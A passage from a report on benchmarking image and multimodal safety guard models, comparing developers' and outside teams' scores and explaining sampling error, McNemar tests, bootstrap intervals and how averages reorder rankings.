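| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | 71% on HarmImageTest | 62.4% on HarmImageTest |
| LlavaGuard | About 86% to 91% on its own set | 75.6% and 81.4% on the same set |
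| ShieldGemma 2 | 85% to 94% on Google's private set | 53.2% on UnsafeBench |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, responses | About 95% on Meta's private set | 34.4% on BeaverTails-V |

Two of the developers' F1 figures are converted from other metrics. Helff and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 91% for LlavaGuard, which corresponds to an F1 of 86% to 91% if the guard is equally accurate on both classes and 30% to 50% of the images are unsafe. Meta reports a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 1.6% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which would give an F1 of 95% on a set that is half unsafe.

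On public sets, outside results are the same as the developer's or up to about 15 points lower. LLaVAShield's outside score on VLGuard is close to its developers' score, which is good evidence that they measured it fairly. GuardReasoner-VL's 9-point drop on HarmImageTest is harder to explain, because the guard's developers made that public set and the guard has an image mode. Developers know which prompt and settings suit their guard, and an outside team may miss some of them. An operator may too, so the outside score is probably closer to what a typical user would get.

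The gaps for private sets are much larger, at 32 to 61 points. Wang and colleagues and *SingGuard* both got 34.4% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, so an error in the tests run outside Meta is unlikely to explain that guard's gap. Most of the difference must come from the test material and its labels, since only Meta's set follows the guard's own taxonomy.

For ShieldGemma 2, much of the gap disappears when the outside test covers only topics that Google's policies cover. Its scores average 89% on Google's own test of three policies and 74% on sexual images, violence and weapons in *SingGuard*. That gap is 15 points, compared with 36 for UnsafeBench. The remaining 15 points could come from narrower definitions, unfamiliar images, the share of unsafe images or the shared interface.

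A developer's result on a private set can still be useful to its own team, for example to compare two versions of a guard. But nobody else can check the result, and these two cases suggest that it is a poor guide to how the guard will score on other sets.

### Who runs the comparisons?

Most of the comparisons come from teams that built one of the guards being compared. Wang and colleagues, *SingGuard*, *PGuard*, *Shieldstral*, and Zhu and colleagues each introduce a guard, and that guard has the best average in the paper's main results on images or on images with text. None of the four newest guards (SafeAtlas Guard, SingGuard, PGuard and Shieldstral) appears in the other three guards' papers, so these comparisons include no independent check of their scores.

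A guard can rank first in its developers' own paper for reasons other than bias. A team whose guard finished behind its rivals might not publish, and newer guards often have better base models and more training data. The cross-paper table also shows no sign that teams ran rival guards carelessly on conversations. Researchers in Shanghai, at Ant Group and at Alibaba all had a reason to make Llama Guard 4 look weak, but their scores for it on VLGuard are within 1.2 points of each other.

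The choices around the scores leave more room for an advantage. Wang and colleagues and *PGuard* tuned thresholds for their own guards while most rivals kept their defaults. A team also decides which tasks go into the average. Two of the seven multimodal tasks in the comparison by Wang and colleagues use images alone, which are unfamiliar input for a conversation guard. Here are the averages with and without those two tasks:

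| Guard | All seven tasks | Five tasks with text |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 69.8% | 79.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.1% | 54.2% |

SafeAtlas Guard's lead over Nemotron falls from 10 points to 4, and Nemotron moves from fifth to second among the guards from other teams. Including image-only tasks is reasonable because SafeAtlas Guard is also meant to judge images, but the average over five tasks is more relevant to an operator who needs a guard only for a chat product.

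*Omni-UBench* is closer to an outside comparison, since its main product is a benchmark and the best dedicated guard in its results was OmniGuard, from another team. But the *Omni-UBench* team, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, trained three of the eight guards it tested. Three of its members also worked on PGuard, which isn't among the eight.

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models from many companies, compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, which also makes them. The partnership doesn't show that any score is wrong, and others can check results on public test sets. A partner's interests could more easily affect the choice of test sets, competitors and settings, or how the results are combined into a ranking. The comparison covers only text guards, so image guards still lack an independent test.

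### Which causes produce the largest gaps?

The table ranks the causes by the largest gap found for each. "Shown" means that a test or calculation changed only that factor, and "inferred" means that the factor is the best explanation for a difference between papers.

| Cause | Largest gap, in F1 points | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different test material and labels | 61 | Llama Guard 3 Vision on Meta's set and BeaverTails-V | Inferred, though two outside runs agree |
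| How a conversation guard receives a bare image | 41 | Llama Guard 4 on UnsafeBench | Inferred |
| Judgment target | 35 | LLaVAShield on BeaverTails-V | Shown |
| Whether and how an image guard receives text | 34 | LlavaGuard on SPA-VL requests | Inferred |
| How the harness reads the answer | 32 | WildGuard on XSTest responses | Inferred |
| Version of the test set | 19 | An image guard on VLGuard's images or pairs | Shown by calculation |
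| Rule for refusals and unreadable answers | 17 | The invented test with 15 refusals | Shown by calculation |
| Size of the guard | 12 | GuardReasoner-VL on BeaverTails-V responses | Shown |
| Prompt wording | 10 | GPT-4V on UnsafeBench | Shown |
| Missing images | Under 6 | LlavaGuard on its own set | Inferred |

The order of causes in the table is rough, because several can act at once and some have been tested only once. The figure for prompt wording is probably too low, since it comes from three prompts and one model. Gaps of one or two points don't belong in the table, since chance can produce them on a test set as small as BeaverTails-V.

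The explanations for four of the five largest gaps are inferences, mainly because papers publish final scores without the exact input and raw output for each item. One of those inferences would be easy to test. Someone could run Llama Guard 4 on the 2,040 UnsafeBench test images with each of the three teams' prompts. This would take 6,120 verdicts and show whether the prompts explain the difference between 7% and 49%.

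## How large must a gap between two guards be before it counts?

Many published gaps between guards are only one to four points, and chance can produce a gap of that size. A test set contains only a small sample of the images a guard might receive, and a different sample would give a different score, a variation called sampling error.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. If a guard has accuracy *a* on *n* items, the standard error of its score is

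SE = sqrt(a × (1 − a) / n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For an accuracy of 85% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the interval runs from about 82% to 88%. The same calculation for other test sets gives these margins:

| Test set | Items | Margin at 85% accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One category of BeaverTails-V | About 30 | 12.8 |
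| Google's test of ShieldGemma 2, one policy | About 500 | 3.1 |
| LlavaGuard's set, images still available | 720 | 2.6 |
| VLGuard, images | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| UnsafeBench, test part | 2,037 | 1.6 |
| HarmImageTest | 3,295 | 1.2 |
| The text benchmark of Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 | 0.2 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Recall has a wider margin than accuracy because it is calculated from only the unsafe items. Google's test for violence and gore has about 160 unsafe images, so a recall of 85% there would have a margin of 5.5 points.

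These margins account only for chance in which examples were sampled. Harsh and colleagues' recall figures have margins of about half a point or less, but their decision to count "controversial" as unsafe moved Qwen Guard from tenth place to first. All 35,938 of their safe texts come from one source, so their false positive rates might be quite different on other safe text, however small the margin.

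### Leads of one to four points

F1 has its own margin. It ignores the safe items that a guard correctly passes, so fewer items determine it. Let *m* be the number of items that are unsafe, flagged or both, and *q* the share of those that are true positives. Then

F1 = 2q / (1 + q), with SE ≈ 2 / (1 + q)² × sqrt(q × (1 − q) / m)

In the first section's example of 100 images, only 46 affect the F1 of 79%, so its margin is about 10 points.

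The next table applies this to some published leads. Its margins are calculated as if the two guards' results came from separate samples. The calculation also assumes that each guard's precision equals its recall and that half the images in LlavaGuard's set are unsafe.

| Lead | Items | Size of lead | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's larger version over its smaller one, on its own set (balanced accuracy, from Helff and colleagues) | 824 | 2.1 | 3 |
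| LlavaGuard over SafeAtlas Guard, on LlavaGuard's set (F1, from Wang and colleagues) | 824 | 3.9 | 5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion, over Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, on VLGuard (F1, from Wang and colleagues) | 1,558 | 1.6 | 2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard over SafeGuard-VL, on UnsafeBench (F1, from Song and colleagues) | 2,037 | 1.7 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma 2 over LlavaGuard, on Google's violence test (F1) | About 500 | 31 | 8 |

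Only the last lead is larger than its margin. The other four may still be real, because both guards judged the same items in each case, and comparing them item by item can give a much smaller margin.

### Comparing guards item by item

Suppose two guards judge the same 1,000 items:

| | Guard B right | Guard B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A right | 828 | 38 | 866 |
| Guard A wrong | 22 | 112 | 134 |
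| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Guard A leads by 1.6 points. If the two guards were tested on separate samples, the margin of error on that lead would be 3.1 points, and equally good guards would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

But the 940 items on which both are right or both are wrong tell us nothing about which guard is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 60. If the guards were equally accurate, each of those 60 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

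(38 − 22)² / (38 + 22) = 4.27

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.039. Equally accurate guards would therefore produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time. The margin on the lead falls to 1.5 points, giving an interval from 0.1 to 3.1.

That p-value relies on an approximation. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly and gives 0.052, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A 1.6-point lead on 1,000 items is a borderline result, and researchers shouldn't choose whichever version of the test favors them. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, reports that its model led a rival by 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.9 and a p-value of 0.0265 from the exact test.

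As a quick check, the two counts should differ by more than about twice the square root of their sum. Here they differ by 16, which is just above the threshold of about 15 (twice the square root of 60).

The more often two guards disagree, the larger the gap between them must be to count. Because the only verdicts are safe and unsafe, one guard must be right whenever they disagree. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 disagree on at least 345 of VLGuard's 1,558 pairs. At that rate, two guards would need an accuracy gap of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.5 points for the pair in the example.

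Miller also calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference, under assumptions that match two guards disagreeing on 11% of items. If they disagree on 20%, the same formula gives about 1,700 items for a 3-point difference and 15,700 for a 1-point difference. None of the image test sets in the first table is large enough to reliably detect a 1-point difference between guards that disagree that often.

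Comparing a guard with many others makes a chance "significant" difference more likely. If a new guard is no better than any of 12 rivals and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one test will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons.

### Bootstrap intervals for F1

McNemar's test compares accuracy, but most papers on guards report F1. The usual way to get an interval for F1 is the bootstrap. From a test set of 100 images, a program draws 100 at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It computes F1 on that sample and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For the 100 images above, it would run from about 68% to 88%.

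Published intervals on small sets are wide too. *Multimodal Ordinal Modeling of Alzheimer's Disease Severity* (2026), a medical imaging paper, tested its model on 776 people, close to the number of images in LlavaGuard's set. It reports a macro F1 of 59.1% with a bootstrap interval from 55.0% to 62.9%.

To compare two guards, the program draws images, keeps both guards' verdicts on each image together, and records the difference in F1. Pairing the verdicts gives the same benefit as McNemar's test. *MemEye* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' visual memory, compares pairs of methods in the same way. It states that its intervals leave out uncertainty about the model that grades the answers. For guards, the equivalent would be uncertainty about the reference labels.

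The program should draw whole groups of related items. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping. VLGuard uses each harmless image twice, and PolicyShiftBench makes 2,000 cases from 265 images. PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy of 78.1% on PolicyShiftBench has a margin of error of 1.8 points if all 2,000 cases are independent, but 5 points if the guard is either right on every case from an image or wrong on all of them. The true margin could be close to 1.8 points, because the correct answer changes with the policy for almost every image, but calculating it requires the guard's verdict on each case.

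### Who reports uncertainty?

Most papers on image guards don't report variation between runs, but Song and colleagues ran most models three times and report the standard deviation. For PolicyShiftGuard, it was 0.0 on every measure of accuracy. The largest standard deviation in F1 was 2.2 points, for a small general-purpose model. PolicyShiftGuard's closest rival, Gemini 3 Flash, has no published figure for variation between runs.

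Song and colleagues make clear that these standard deviations measure variation between runs, not sampling error. Each run used the same model, prompt and test items, so a guard that always gives the same answers has a standard deviation of zero, however small the test set is. Repeated runs matter for guards that write out their reasoning with some randomness. Miller recommends averaging several answers to each question, or using the token probabilities when the model answers directly.

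For text guards, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports bootstrap intervals for F1 and exact McNemar tests. On one dataset, Mamba-GPU was right on 1,962 texts that WildGuard got wrong, and WildGuard was right on only 130 that Mamba-GPU got wrong. Of 30 pairs of models, 29 differed by far more than chance could explain. The exception was Mamba-GPU against PromptGuard on another dataset (p = 0.076). A tiny p-value rules out chance, but the winner may still have benefited from familiar data or a better-chosen threshold.

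Wang and colleagues, *SingGuard* and *Shieldstral* give single F1 scores in their main results. Error bars can also be misleadingly small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### How an average can reorder a ranking

An average over several test sets has less sampling error than a score on one, but it depends on which sets the authors include. *SingGuard* averages F1 over six image sets. The table shows the seven highest-ranked models from other developers, with and without UnsafeBench:

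| Model | All six sets | Rank | Without UnsafeBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 85.7% | 1 | 86.0% | 3 |
| LLaVAShield | 82.9% | 2 | 87.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1% | 3 | 86.5% | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.7% | 4 | 81.2% | 6 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 78.9% | 5 | 80.8% | 7 |
| LlavaGuard | 78.1% | 6 | 82.2% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9% | 7 | 83.5% | 4 |

All seven models change rank, although SingGuard's own models stay ahead of them. GuardReasoner-VL's first place depends on UnsafeBench, which supplied some of its training images. That overlap is a reason to leave UnsafeBench out, but it is also the broadest of the six datasets, which is a reason to keep it. A paper could print the averages with and without it.

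Some averages count one source twice. *SingGuard* averages eight scores for images with text, and two of them come from the requests and responses in MMDS, the dataset made by LLaVAShield's developers. LLaVAShield leads GPT-5.1 by 4.9 points over all eight scores and by 0.2 points without the two from MMDS. Song and colleagues average four scores, two of which come from their own benchmark. The smaller GuardReasoner-VL beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, by 19 points on that average but is slightly behind on the two scores from other test sets.

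*Shieldstral* averages three image sets equally, so one image in LlavaGuard's set counts 2.8 times as much as one in UnsafeBench. Weighting by size would give UnsafeBench more than half the total weight. Equal weights make sense if each set represents a different use, but they also let a small, noisy set determine the ranking.

In Wang and colleagues' main result, SafeAtlas Guard leads the smaller GuardReasoner-VL by an average of 4.1 points over seven tasks, but half of that lead comes from one task, the responses in BeaverTails-V, where it is ahead by 14.3 points. Without that task, the average lead is 2.4 points. SafeAtlas Guard is ahead by 3 to 5 points on four of the remaining tasks and slightly behind on the other two, the requests in BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL.

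Sampling error on the test items can't explain a 4.1-point lead, since the margin of error on the difference between the two averages is only about 1.5 points. But an operator wants to know which guard would do better on a new dataset, and seven tasks are too few to say with confidence. If the seven were a random sample of possible test sets, the interval for the average lead would run from about −1 to 9 points. This is only a rough guide, because they aren't a random sample.

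### Designing a fair comparison

A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the effects of different prompts, policies, thresholds or training data. To separate a guard's skill from these effects, an evaluator would have to control them in the same study:

1. Run every guard in one harness, and publish the exact input and raw output for each item. The computing is cheap. At the speeds Song and colleagues measured, 10,000 items would take Llama Guard 4 about 46 minutes and the larger GuardReasoner-VL about nine hours.
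2. State the judgment target and the policy. Run each guard once with its own policy and format and once with a shared policy, so that the difference between the two scores shows how much the setup matters. This doubles the computing, and someone has to write the shared policy.
3. Report results on the categories that all the guards claim to cover, next to results on the full set. This needs category labels and leaves fewer items, so the margins grow.
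4. Apply one threshold rule. Either every guard keeps its default, or the evaluator tunes every guard's threshold on the same validation data. Tuning requires extra labelled items and works only for guards whose probabilities the evaluator can read.
5. Publish recall at several false positive rates. This costs almost nothing once the probabilities are available. It is harder for guards that reason first, because the final probability depends on the reasoning they happened to write.
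6. Check whether test images appear in each guard's training data. Matching images is cheap, but often only the developers have the training data. The alternative is to collect and label new images, which is probably the most expensive step.
7. Have people relabel the items on which the guards disagree, using the stated policy and without knowing which guard gave which verdict.
8. Compare the guards item by item, draw whole groups of related items in the bootstrap, and recompute each average with one test set left out. This takes little more than an analyst's time. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for such comparisons and notes that all its methods are decades old.

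To check the gap in accuracy between two guards, people need to relabel only the items on which the guards disagree, because the other items can't change the gap. In the McNemar example, that means 60 items. If five of the 38 items that favoured guard A turned out to be mislabelled, the split would become 33 to 27, the lead would fall to 0.6 points and the p-value would rise to about 0.44. Five wrong labels in 1,000 would therefore be enough to make the gap statistically insignificant. Estimating each guard's actual accuracy, or the gap in F1, would also require checking a random sample of the items on which the guards agree.

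The next table shows how far four existing comparisons follow these steps in their main results on images:

| Step | Wang and colleagues | *SingGuard* | Song and colleagues | *Shieldstral* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some guard-specific settings |
| Stated target | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Shared policy | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Matched categories | No | Partly, through sets with a single harm | Yes, through the policies | No |
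| Common threshold rule | No | Yes, written verdicts | Yes, written verdicts | Yes, defaults |
| Score curves | No | No | No | No |
| Overlap checks | Own guard only | Own guard only | Own guard only | Own guard only |
| Relabelled disputed items | No | No | No | No |
| Item-by-item test | No | No | No | No |

Song and colleagues follow the most steps, but they test the guards under a shared policy, which favours those built to take a new policy with each image. Testing the other guards again under their own policies would show how much of PolicyShiftGuard's lead comes from this advantage.

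None of the four relabels the disputed items, although doing so for a single pair of guards would be quick. For GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, VLGuard has at least 345 disputed items. If three people each spent ten seconds on every item, relabeling them would take about three hours of work in total.
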